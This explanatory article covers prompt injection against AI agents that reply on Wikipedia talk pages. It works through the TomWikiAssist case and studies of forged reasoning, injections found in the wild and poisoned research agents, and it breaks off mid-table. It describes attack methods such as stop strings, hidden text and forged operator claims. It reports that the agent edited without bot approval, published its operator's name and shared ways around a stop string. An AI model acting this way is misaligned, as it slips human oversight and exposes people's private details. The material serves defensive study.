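# Prompt injection against AI agents that can write on public talk pages

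## Talk pages, AI agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will process, and the model follows the instructions in that text instead of those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs the software and is responsible for it. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, because an agent that follows a hostile instruction may send an email, change a file or publish a page, while a chatbot only produces text it should not have.

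Wikis expose agents directly to this attack. On a site such as Wikipedia, articles and user accounts have public discussion pages, known as talk pages, where strangers leave messages and expect answers. An agent that answers these messages reads text that anyone can write, and its replies are public. The English Wikipedia had to deal with one such agent, TomWikiAssist, in March 2026.

### Talk pages and blocks

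Wikipedia keeps an article and the discussion about it on separate pages. The article Australia has a companion called Talk:Australia, where editors argue over sources, propose changes and ask each other to explain edits. Each user account also has a talk page, which works as a public inbox. Under Wikipedia's talk page guidelines, discussion on all these pages should help improve the encyclopedia. But this is a rule of conduct, and a comment on any subject normally appears as soon as its author saves it.

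Almost anyone can write on a talk page, so an attacker needs no registered account or reputation to put text in front of an agent. Since November 2025 the English Wikipedia has shown edits by logged-out visitors under a temporary account name, such as "~2025-01234-78", instead of an IP address (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, in The Signpost, the community's newspaper).

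To reply, an editor adds text below the earlier comment and signs it. The reply link adds the signature automatically, while an editor working on the page's source types four tildes, which the software turns into a username and a time. The signature is ordinary text, so a commenter can forge it. The guidelines forbid impersonating another editor or falsely claiming to be an administrator, and readers can look up any account's real access level in a public list. An agent that fetches only the page's text can see a commenter's claim to be an administrator but not the list needed to check it.

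The software notifies users when someone writes on their user talk page or "pings" them by linking their username in a signed comment elsewhere. If an operator has set an agent to start work whenever it receives a notification, a stranger can control both what the agent reads and when it reads it.

Every save creates a new version of the page and adds a line to the page history with the account's name, the time and an edit summary, which is a short note explaining the change. Earlier versions normally stay readable, so a sentence deleted from the live page remains in the record until someone with special rights hides the old version. Anyone can also view a "diff", which shows exactly what one edit changed. The guidelines recommend diffs for citing other people's remarks because a diff stays the same after someone alters or archives the comment. Edit summaries are also public, so an agent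 that saves a reply publishes both the reply and its summary.

Administrators, the volunteers who can restrict other users, may block an account that causes trouble. The default under Wikipedia's blocking policy is a sitewide block, which stops the account from editing any page except its own user talk page, where the owner can appeal. A resolved task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the tracker for work on the wikis' software, made the same exception the default on all Wikimedia wikis. Administrators can remove talk-page access with a separate option, but the policy reserves this for continued abuse of the page and for serious threats, accusations or attempts to expose someone's identity. Another option, also off by default, stops the account from sending email through the wiki. A partial block covers only up to ten chosen pages or whole classes of page. Blocked users can still read the site.

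Under Wikipedia's banning policy, a ban is a formal prohibition, usually imposed by the community or its Arbitration Committee. It has no technical effect until an administrator adds a block to enforce it.

The blocking policy is stricter for automated accounts. An unapproved bot that edits outside its own or its operator's user pages faces an immediate and indefinite block. Administrators should turn off autoblock, which would extend the block to the bot's IP address and affect the operator or other bots that share it. The bot's edits count as edits by the person responsible for it. An agent under a default block of this kind can still read the whole wiki and exchange messages with strangers on one public page, its own talk page.

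### One turn of an agent's loop

The word "agent" had many competing meanings until recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the surrounding program runs when the model calls it, such as one that fetches a web page, opens a file or saves an edit.

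In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, one turn of such a loop begins when a message arrives. The program then assembles the context, runs the model, executes tools and stores the result, according to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. The context is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next step. A turn that begins on a talk page would go as follows.

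OpenClaw can start work when it receives a message or a request through a webhook, an address where it accepts requests from other software. An operator could connect wiki notifications to either. When a notification arrives, OpenClaw assembles a system prompt from its own base text, descriptions of the agent's skills, background files from the agent's workspace and any settings for that run. The prompt includes the operator's instructions and any notes in the background files about the operator or earlier work.

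The model runs on this text and outputs a request to use a tool, in this case one that fetches the talk page. The program carries out the request and adds the page's text to the context. The operator's instructions and the stranger's comment are now in a single sequence of text. The model runs again on this longer sequence and outputs a reply or another tool request, for instance to look up a source or open a local file. This can repeat several times before the turn ends.

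Before running a tool, OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which lists the expected fields and their types. This catches malformed requests, but a request to save a well-formed edit passes regardless of what prompted it. The tool then saves the reply under the agent's account, and OpenClaw stores the exchange in the session's transcript, so a comment from one turn can remain in the context in later turns. Unless the operator has added an approval step, no person reads the comment before the agent acts on it, or the reply before it becomes public.

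### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because trusted and untrusted text share the model's context. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the model's interface. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the system will later read by itself, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the user becomes the victim.

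The direct form came first. According to McHugh, who works at the security company Preamble, the company found the weakness in 2022 and called it "command injection"; Willison independently introduced the name "prompt injection" soon afterwards. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues presented the indirect form at the Black Hat security conference, with the paper *Not what you've signed up for*. Willison wrote in *Compromising LLMs* that the paper was the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen.

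The meaning of "prompt injection" is still unsettled. Many people use the term when a user persuades a model to produce something forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that jailbreaking and treats it as a separate problem, while OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software vulnerabilities, classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Willison separates the two because developers who equate them tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, and so overlook a risk to their own users' data.

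An attack through a talk page is indirect, since the commenter can reach the agent only through a page it reads. Unlike a hidden line in a web page, the attack appears where many legitimate comments are also requests, such as to add a source, fix a date or explain a deletion. An agent that ignored every instruction in a comment would be useless there, so its operator cannot simply forbid it to act on page text. The agent has to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones using only the text.

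### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type SQL into a web form and have the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with empty slots and the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot interpret that text as part of the command.

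In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar cure. A language model has no separate slots for instructions and data. It receives both as one run of tokens, the fragments into which the software cuts text, and works entirely by predicting the next token. Developers can put tags around untrusted text, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or scan incoming text for attacks. David C accepts that some of these techniques make an attack harder, but they only lower the odds of success, whereas a parameterised query removes the possibility of SQL injection. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

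Willison and David C disagree less than the titles suggest. Both attribute the attack to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and both hold that no method prevents it with full reliability. McHugh uses the SQL analogy to describe how an attack is put together but not as a guide to defence, which seems right.

David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The description fits a talk page well, because a stranger who cannot open the operator's files or log in as the agent can still write to the agent, which may be able to do both.

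Prompt injection does not succeed on every attempt, even against a confusable model. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and invited the public to extract its secrets by email. About 6,000 attempts failed, as Willison recounted in June 2026 in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. Willison took this as a sign that AI companies' training has made attacks much harder, but he still advised against any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a run of failures cannot rule out a more skilful attacker.

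### The lethal trifecta

An agent that has followed a hostile instruction can leak private data only if it can reach such data and has some way to send it out. Willison's name for the dangerous combination is the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Where all three are present, an attacker can try to have the agent fetch the data and deliver it. On an agent that answers a talk page they take these forms:

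- Private data is whatever the agent can reach and the public cannot. It may be the operator's files or email, passwords and access keys, notes from earlier sessions, or the system prompt itself.
- Untrusted content is the talk page, along with any article, edit summary or linked website the agent reads while it prepares an answer.
- External communication is the power to save an edit, since a public reply can serve as the attacker's return channel, the route by which the result comes back. Web requests and email are further routes if the agent has those tools.

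Willison's example of a single product with all of these properties is a connector that gave models access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read private code stores and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests, which are proposals to change code. A public issue tracker resembles a talk page in that strangers write on it and the agent's contributions can be public.

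An agent that answers talk page messages necessarily reads untrusted content and communicates externally. Its operator determines how much private data it can reach. An agent on a dedicated machine with only a wiki account has little to leak, although the account's login details must be stored somewhere. The same agent on the operator's own laptop, with access to the home directory and mailbox, meets all of Willison's conditions.

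### Leaked data, damaging edits and stalled agents

The trifecta describes leaks, but attackers can also use injected instructions for other purposes. McHugh classifies payloads by function, a payload being the part of an injection that specifies what the model should do. Three of these classes (exfiltration, action and denial of service) correspond to the main harms on a talk page, and each requires something different of the agent.

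A data leak, or exfiltration, requires all three parts of the trifecta. It mainly harms the operator and anyone whose details the operator holds. It is hard to undo because a reader may have copied the data before anyone hides the edit.

An agent that can read comments and save pages can make damaging edits without access to private data. It can insert a false statement into an article, delete a passage or insult another editor, all under its own name and with whatever trust its account has earned. Other editors can revert such edits, but this takes volunteers' time. Willison describes an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which hidden instructions in one document caused the assistant to copy them into the next, which then spread the attack further. An attack could spread in a similar way on a wiki where several agents read each other's edits. Agents also do damage by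 accident, for example by deleting the wrong file, which Willison treats as a separate safety problem. On a wiki, an accidental edit may look the same in the page history as one caused by a planted instruction, and telling them apart requires the operator's logs.

Stalling an agent is the easiest attack, because the agent only has to read the attacker's text. McHugh's examples of denial of service include flooding the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, until the agent can no longer work. A single short comment can also halt an agent if it contains a stop string, a sequence of characters that makes the underlying model refuse to continue. The attacker does not need to get any data back, so even an agent without permission to edit is vulnerable. Editors who regard the agent as an unapproved bot may count the stall as a success, and some of the people who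 post such text will be trying to protect the wiki.

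## The TomWikiAssist case on Wikipedia, March 2026

TomWikiAssist was an English Wikipedia account run by an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. In March 2026 editors identified it as an agent, blocked it and questioned it on its talk page. The agent named its operator in its replies, and a stop string appeared twice in comments on the same page.

*TomWikiAssist*, published in the Wikipedia newsletter The Wikipedian, gives the fullest chronology. Its author disclosed using Claude to help analyse the long talk pages. The agent published its own account on a blog under the name clawtom, which it also used on GitHub. Much of the press coverage draws on 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, for which the operator answered questions. A language model can give a false account of its own actions, so the blog's claims are most reliable where code or a human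 witness supports them.

### How the account began editing

The operator described how the case began in an interview quoted in *did a chatbot spontaneously post a negative blog post against its treatment*, a thread on Skeptics Stack Exchange. He heard of OpenClaw in January, when a friend sent him a link to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After setting up an agent, he asked it whether Wikipedia had a page on the Kurzweil-Kapor Turing Test, a public wager about machine intelligence. It found none, and he suggested that it create or edit one. The agent worked out that it needed a user account, which required an email address. He supplied the email account and left the rest to the agent.

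The operator told TomWikiAssist to write about whatever it found interesting. It wrote about holonic manufacturing, which he had never heard of, and told him that the idea came from Moltbook. If so, text from strangers on Moltbook was influencing what the agent published on Wikipedia before anyone tried to interfere with it.

Its other articles included Long Bets, Constitutional AI (a method of training models) and Scalable Oversight (the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. Editors have since replaced it with a redirect.

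According to The Wikipedian and the operator, the agent ran on OpenClaw, but its blog posts end with a line stating that it runs on NanoClaw, a separate program. The code changes made after the first stop string were also to NanoClaw, so the blog is probably right about the software in use by March. The operator may have switched programs after January.

The start date is also uncertain. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) put the first edits in the first week of March, less than a week before editors flagged the account. But in a blog passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent claimed to have edited "for weeks". IBTimes UK also referred to weeks of editing, which contradicts its own start date. The operator's story fits either version.

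None of the three reports gives the number of edits. The agent wrote that it had been editing "at scale", while The Wikipedian observed that it edited at the pace and volume of a human editor. Wikipedia keeps a public list of each account's contributions, which would show the start date and the total, but none of the three reports cites it.

### The warning and the disclosure

According to The Wikipedian, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. *Being Flagged* (clawtom, 2026), a post dated 7 March, describes a warning that clawtom received that day from an editor called SecretSpectre. The warning was a standard first-level notice that an edit looked like chatbot output and might contain invented citations. The two dates may refer to separate notices or to the same notice in different time zones.

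The agent replied that it was an AI agent built with Claude and put a notice saying so on its user page. The Wikipedian called this disclosure voluntary. In its own post, the agent said that it added the notice only after the warning and conceded that the notice should have been there from the start. The disclosure may still have been voluntary, since no one seems to have ordered it, but editors had already recognised the writing as AI-generated by then.

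The same post mentions that another editor had earlier pointed out citation errors in the Constitutional AI article, and that the agent fixed them the same day. This exchange was normal and useful. But by the agent's account, a stranger's message was enough to make it change an article, and its operator did not review its edits before they went live.

Editors also asked about bot approval, and the agent said it had not applied. It later explained that it disliked the slow approval process, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

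### The first stop string and the block

An editor then posted a stop string on the agent's talk page. According to The Wikipedian, it worked and the agent fell silent.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, a post dated 9 March, described the effect from the operator's side. Whenever a scheduled run fetched the talk page, the session ended without an error message, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug. The logs did show violations of the model's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. The operator and agent therefore removed the Wikipedia task first, but this did not fix the problem. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

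The string was by then in the context stored from earlier runs, which probably explains why dropping the task did not help. The comment continued to disrupt the agent after it had stopped visiting Wikipedia. The operator had to clear the stored context and change the code to replace the string before the text reached the model.

An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot. The agent called this "Fair" in a later post. Editors adopted Wikipedia's broader rule against AI-written article text only on 20 March, so it cannot have been the reason for the block (Malwarebytes misdates the rule to 2025). The guideline in force at the time barred only using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab (2026).

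Accounts differ on whether the first string came before or after the block. The Wikipedian put it before. In *The Interrogation*, a post of 12 March, clawtom put both strings after the block and attributed both to the same editor. Neither account gives times.

### How the operator's name became public

After the block, the agent could still edit its own talk page, as blocks allow by default. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby returned to the page and asked what the account was for, in case the agent was still active. A day later, the agent posted a long answer that, according to The Wikipedian, included the full name of its alleged operator.

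The question was ordinary, and no source suggests that it contained a hidden instruction or a trick. The agent had access to its operator's name and included it in a public reply, which was also saved in the page history.

The accounts differ on whether editors had asked for the operator's name. The Wikipedian stated that the agent volunteered it. In *The Interrogation*, the agent listed "Who runs this?" among the editors' questions and did not mention supplying the answer. It also quoted a question in which Chaotic Enby used the operator's first name and asked whether he had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to by itself. Chaotic Enby therefore knew the first name by then, which fits The Wikipedian's version better, though the agent's post does not give the order of all the questions.

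The agent replied that its operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that he had learned of the edits when the editors did. This matches the operator's interview, except that he had suggested it write about the Kurzweil-Kapor test.

Another editor asked the agent to identify its operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. The agent declined, but it had already published the operator's name, which made such details easy to look for. The editor then emailed the account to ask whether the operator was the person behind it, and the agent did not answer.

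The Wikipedian treated the name as unconfirmed and had received no reply from the person it believed to be the operator. He later acknowledged his role to 404 Media. According to Gizmodo, he also objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent. None of these accounts reports that he had told the agent to keep his name private, so the agent may not have broken any instruction by disclosing it. They also don't report that it revealed a password, an access key or a private file. The case is evidence that an agent can disclose personal information in answer to a simple question, but not that anyone used a talk page to steal credentials.

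The disclosure also created a problem for Wikipedia, which strictly enforces a rule against revealing other users' real identities. The Wikipedian pointed out that it is unclear who is responsible when an automated account reveals a name, or whether it matters that the name is correct. A model can also invent a name, which might expose someone with no connection to the account.

### The second stop string and the code change

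Soon after the agent's long answer, an editor posted the stop string again, and the agent continued to reply. It identified the string on the talk page as a prompt injection technique. In *The Interrogation* it wrote that the string "Doesn't affect my responses". Gizmodo reported that the kill switch had failed.

These statements fit only the second attempt. The agent confirmed in a post on 9 March that the string had previously ended its sessions, which agrees with The Wikipedian's account. The editor whom the agent later accused of misconduct searched the public code history on GitHub and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Most likely, the string worked until the operator began filtering it out.

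The agent's account gave a similar explanation on 13 March, in a proposed change to NanoClaw's shared code titled *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*. The change would remove the string from web pages and search results before the model received them. In the proposal's description, the agent claimed that this filter had caught the string on Wikipedia.

A reviewer found that the submitted filter had no effect. It returned the cleaned text under field names the surrounding software did not recognise, so the original text would still have reached the model. The agent's account corrected the mistake the next day. The filter as submitted therefore cannot explain why the second string failed. A more likely cause is the separate change the operator had already made to his own copy.

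An editor and the operator each had some control over the agent through the text it read. The editor, who had no access to the operator's machine, stopped the agent with a comment, and the operator got it working again by filtering one known string out of the model's input. That filter does not block other instructions in a comment.

### The complaint and the loss of talk-page access

The agent next opened a section on its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the title. It accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot, and described the stop string as harassment. It also called the requests for its operator's identity a personal attack on a private individual, although it had published his name itself.

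Complaints of this kind normally go to a noticeboard where administrators deal with incidents. The agent used the one page it could still edit to say that its block prevented it from posting on the noticeboard, and to ask any uninvolved editor to file the complaint on its behalf. The Wikipedian does not report that anyone filed it, or cite any noticeboard thread about the account.

An administrator then removed the agent's talk-page access, which the agent reported in a blog post dated 12 March. Neither The Wikipedian nor the agent gives the administrator's reason or mentions concern about leaks of private data. The Wikipedian reports the removal directly after the complaint, which suggests a connection but does not establish one. Either the complaint or the naming of the operator could have met the blocking policy's conditions for removing access.

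### The blog, Moltbook and the operator's part

The agent could no longer post on Wikipedia but could still publish elsewhere. In a post titled *The Interrogation*, it accepted the block and objected to the questions about its operator and its independence. The Wikipedian noted that the post left out the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote about the stop string on Moltbook. According to Malwarebytes, it explained there how it had found the problem and offered other agents ways around it.

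The agent was already blogging about its work while it could still edit its talk page, with posts about the warning and the first stop string dated 7 and 9 March, although several reports presented the blog as its reaction to losing access. The operator told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the Wikipedia experience. According to the answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange, he had instructed it to keep a public diary, but the interview passages quoted there do not include that instruction. The evidence favours some human prompting and gives little support to press descriptions of an angry agent that decided to retaliate.

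Some Wikipedia editors had suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person posing as an agent. One argued, in a long discussion of AI agents that had begun in mid-February, that editors should proceed the same way in either case. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, at the Administrators' Noticeboard. It had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it stopped, and an administrator blocked it.

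## How a talk-page comment becomes an instruction, and how often it works

A comment can affect an agent only if the agent's tools pass it to the model. The editors who halted and questioned TomWikiAssist wrote in the body of its talk page, but strangers can also write text in several other places on a wiki. The way the agent fetches the page determines which of this text reaches the model.

### Where text can be planted

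The simplest place to put an injected instruction is an ordinary comment, which anyone can save and every common way of fetching the page will return. A section heading works just as well and appears in more places, because the wiki's software copies it into the edit summaries of replies in that section and into the page owner's notification. An agent that reads its notifications may therefore read a stranger's heading before it opens the page.

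Usernames appear in notifications, signatures and the page history. An attacker has to register to choose one, because the software generates the names of temporary accounts. An edit summary can hold up to 500 characters. It does not appear on the talk page, so it reaches only agents that read the history, a diff or a list of recent changes.

Text on a talk page can also come from a template, which is a separate wiki page that editors insert by writing its name in double braces. The software fills in the template's current text whenever it builds the talk page. Editing a template therefore changes every page that uses it without adding an entry to those pages' histories, so an operator who checked only the talk page's history would miss the change.

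Editors write pages in a markup language called wikitext, which offers two ways to hide a passage from human readers. A wikitext comment stays in the source, but the software leaves it out of the page that readers see. Styling can make a passage invisible in a browser while leaving it in the HTML, the code the browser receives. An agent might fetch the wikitext, the HTML, or plain text that a tool produces by stripping the markup out of the HTML:

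| Where the text sits | Wikitext | HTML | Plain text from the HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment or heading | Present | Present | Present |
| Name in a signature | Displayed name and link | Displayed name and link | Displayed name only |
| Edit summary | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Template | Template's name only | Full text | Full text |
| Wikitext comment | Present | Normally absent | Normally absent |
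| Passage hidden by styling | Present, with the styling | Present, with the styling | Present, with no sign that it was hidden |

Ordinary comments appear in every format, so an operator cannot avoid prompt injection by choosing one over another. But wikitext and HTML show that a passage was hidden and which account a signature links to. Plain text loses both warning signs, which makes a forged name even harder to detect.

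### The parts of an attack

McHugh divides a prompt injection into seven components, which are useful for describing a planted comment. Five are parts of the text itself. The other two are the delivery vector, which is how the text reaches the agent, and the return channel, which is how the results get out.

- **Carrier:** the innocent-looking material around the instruction, such as a request to correct a date. It must seem normal to human editors and relevant enough for the agent to read.
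- **Delivery vector:** the way the text reaches the model, which on a talk page is indirect.
- **Concealment:** anything that hides the instruction from people or filters, such as invisible styling, deliberate misspelling or a switch of language.
- **Context-break:** wording or punctuation that makes the next passage look like a new instruction instead of more page content.
- **Privilege escalation:** text that changes what the agent is willing or able to do. McHugh separates alignment bypass, which overcomes a refusal, from capability abuse, which steers tools the agent already has permission to use.
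- **Payload:** the instruction the attacker wants carried out.
- **Return channel:** the route by which the result reaches the attacker, such as a public reply.

An indirect attack on an agent usually needs only a delivery vector, a carrier, a payload and a return channel. A visible comment needs no concealment, and an agent that is already allowed to open files and post replies needs no alignment bypass. Such an attack could consist entirely of polite English, which would make it hard to spot by its appearance. An attack meant only to cause damage, such as the stop string on TomWikiAssist's page, doesn't need a return channel either.

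McHugh records persistence separately from delivery because text that enters a system once may affect it repeatedly, as the stop string in TomWikiAssist's stored context did.

In McHugh's scheme, labels should follow the attacker's aim rather than the wording, so two comments that ask for the same file in different words count as one technique. That would help editors compare incidents. The scheme is harder to apply when the request is ordinary. When Chaotic Enby asked what TomWikiAssist's account was for, the comment had no payload that an analyst could separate from the innocent text around it, yet the answer included a private name. The scheme is also purely descriptive so far, and McHugh leaves for future work which components make an attack more likely to succeed.

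### Why a model acts on text from a page

The software around a model labels each part of the context with a role, commonly system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, or tool output. A fetched talk page counts as tool output. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user, and models should use tool output as information without obeying instructions in it. If models followed the labels reliably, they would never mistake a talk-page comment for a request from the operator.

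Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a passage mainly by how it sounds. Text that sounds like a user or like the model's own reasoning then gains that role's authority, however it is labelled. They call this role confusion.

The researchers measured this with probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of five role labels so that a probe could learn only the effect of the label. For a token t with internal state h_t, the probe's estimate P(user | h_t) is the token's "Userness". If the label determined which role the model perceives, user-style text inside a tool-output label would score close to zero. It scored between 76% and 88% in four open-weight models.

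Reasoning gave a similar result. In a short conversation about gardening, the passages a model had written as reasoning scored 85% on the matching measure with their correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text.

The researchers then tested an agent on 100 Wikipedia pages. The agent had a command-line shell and a local file of secrets, and its task was to summarise a page. The researchers hid a passage in each page, written as if by a user, that told the agent to upload the secrets to an outside server. A second version of each page added a paragraph of forged reasoning, written to resemble the target model's own and ending with the conclusion that the upload was allowed. A separate model read the transcripts and counted every attempt to send the file, including those that failed.

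The models were all OpenAI's. The plain command worked on 26% of pages against gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and on 0–2% against the others. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% for every model. In one transcript, the agent had received a warning about malicious commands and noted that it should not upload secrets, but it uploaded them after reading the forgery.

Differences between models were larger when the researchers used forged reasoning to support harmful requests in an ordinary chat. The forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17–52% of the time against three versions of GPT-5. Among models from other developers, it succeeded 92% of the time against GLM-4.6, 84% against Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% against Minimax-M2.

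The style of the forgery mattered far more than its argument. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when the researchers rewrote the forgeries in normal prose and kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence for their theory, because if the model's response depended on the argument, absurd justifications should have reduced success more than the change in style did.

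An attacker can claim to be the user instead of imitating a model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues also wrote 212 framings for one fixed upload command, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command's Userness was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. A talk-page comment that claims to come from the agent's operator might have the same effect, and a stranger needs no technical skill to write one.

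The evidence that role confusion is the cause is weaker here than for forged reasoning. A framing could affect the outcome in other ways, although the link remained after the researchers controlled for the role each framing claimed. The researchers also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones. The success rates are probably out of date for new models, because Ye and colleagues expected developers to train models to recognise forged reasoning once it became known.

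Ye and colleagues doubt that such training would solve the underlying problem. A model can resist an injection because it recognises that the text came from outside, or because the request resembles attacks in its training data. Only recognising the source would protect it from new kinds of attack. They think current models rely mostly on resemblance to known attacks, which would explain why the models ignored the plain command but obeyed it when a paragraph of forged reasoning followed.

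### Why talk pages are a hard setting

The agent in the Wikipedia experiment only had to write a summary, so it had no reason to follow any command in the page. But an agent that answers a talk page is supposed to carry out many of the requests it finds there, so it cannot decide whether to act on a comment just by recognising it as outside text.

Familiarity also helps less. A question about which instructions an account is following could be an attacker's first step, or an editor could ask it in the same words to find out whether the account is an unapproved bot. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to suspect dangerous-looking uploads must also suspect legitimate ones, and that the model, rather than people, then decides what to allow. An agent trained to suspect questions about itself would have the same problem on a wiki, where refusing to answer would look evasive.

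Few published tests cover anything similar. LivePI, a benchmark for indirect injection, includes a group-chat setting, where several people can address an agent. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists a 100% attack success rate for all five of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Over the whole benchmark, the same models had rates between 10.7% and 29.6%, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. The gap is consistent with shared conversations being especially difficult for agents, but even 15 successful attacks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

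OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a newer test, a browsing task in which the agent could also reach a simulated message board. Messages already on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and followed the instructions in none.

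This is a large improvement in a setting that looks much like a talk page, with one important difference. Nobody had asked the agent to use the board, so it could do its job perfectly while ignoring every message. An agent can't do that if its operator has told it to answer its talk page.

### What people have planted on the public web

Researchers wrote the attacks in all these tests. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive, to find out what people plant in practice. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan,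 which index internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387.

Very few of these injections resembled an attack through a talk page. In Common Crawl, 220 of the injections (1.8%) came from user interactions such as forum and blog comments, while site owners had written about 81%. More than half of the owners' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that a wiki commenter cannot change.

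The aims were different too. Across the full collection, the most common aim was to disrupt AI systems, often by telling them to produce random text. About 4,100 injections tried to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, and about 3,100 tried to expose AI bots, typically by asking any AI that read the page to include a particular word in its response. Only 13 tried to extract data, and four of those asked for secrets other than a system prompt.

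Data theft through planted comments therefore seems to have been rare on the open web in late 2025. But the search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed talk-page attacks worded as normal requests. Common Crawl also covers little content behind a login.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text, HTML, a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and the raw server response with its headers. The researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the planted instruction in each of the 5,200 runs.

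Injections succeeded most often in plain text, at a rate of 3.9% across all models and 8.0% for small ones. The rate was 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for raw responses. Most of the injections were in hidden parts of the page, and the researchers think the markup revealed that they were hidden, while plain text made them look like normal content.

Some of the difference in success rates comes from errors rather than resistance to the injection. HTML and raw responses are long and overflowed the context window of some models, so 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw runs ended in errors. But snapshots caused errors in only 3.5% of runs and had the same low success rate as HTML, which suggests that page structure offers some protection.

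That protection may not extend to talk pages. An attacker can post an ordinary visible comment, so the only extra information in the markup is the name and links in the signature. The test's success rates are also low partly because many of the injections were crude and aimed at web crawlers, and the task was only to summarise. The rates measure how models handle text that is already on the web, and a determined attacker could write better injections.

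In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for example by warning the user about the page and then answering in the style requested on it. This is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on the model to notice injections.

### Poisoned threads and research agents

Planted text can also mislead an agent without giving it a command. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) tested whether a false recommendation on a public page would appear in reports by deep-research agents, which run many web searches on a question and write up the results with citations.

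The attack depends on agents repeatedly retrieving the same pages. The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For nearly every topic, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for several different questions. An attacker could therefore edit one page and reach people who asked about the topic in different words.

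To avoid polluting the real web, the researchers simulated the edit. Their software intercepted search results on the way to the agent. Whenever the target page appeared, it added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the end of the search engine's short extract. If the search did not return the page, the agent never received the planted text. With one target page per topic, the results were as follows:

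| System | Agent retrieved the planted text | Report named the invented entity | Report named it, among runs that retrieved the text |
|---|---|---|---|
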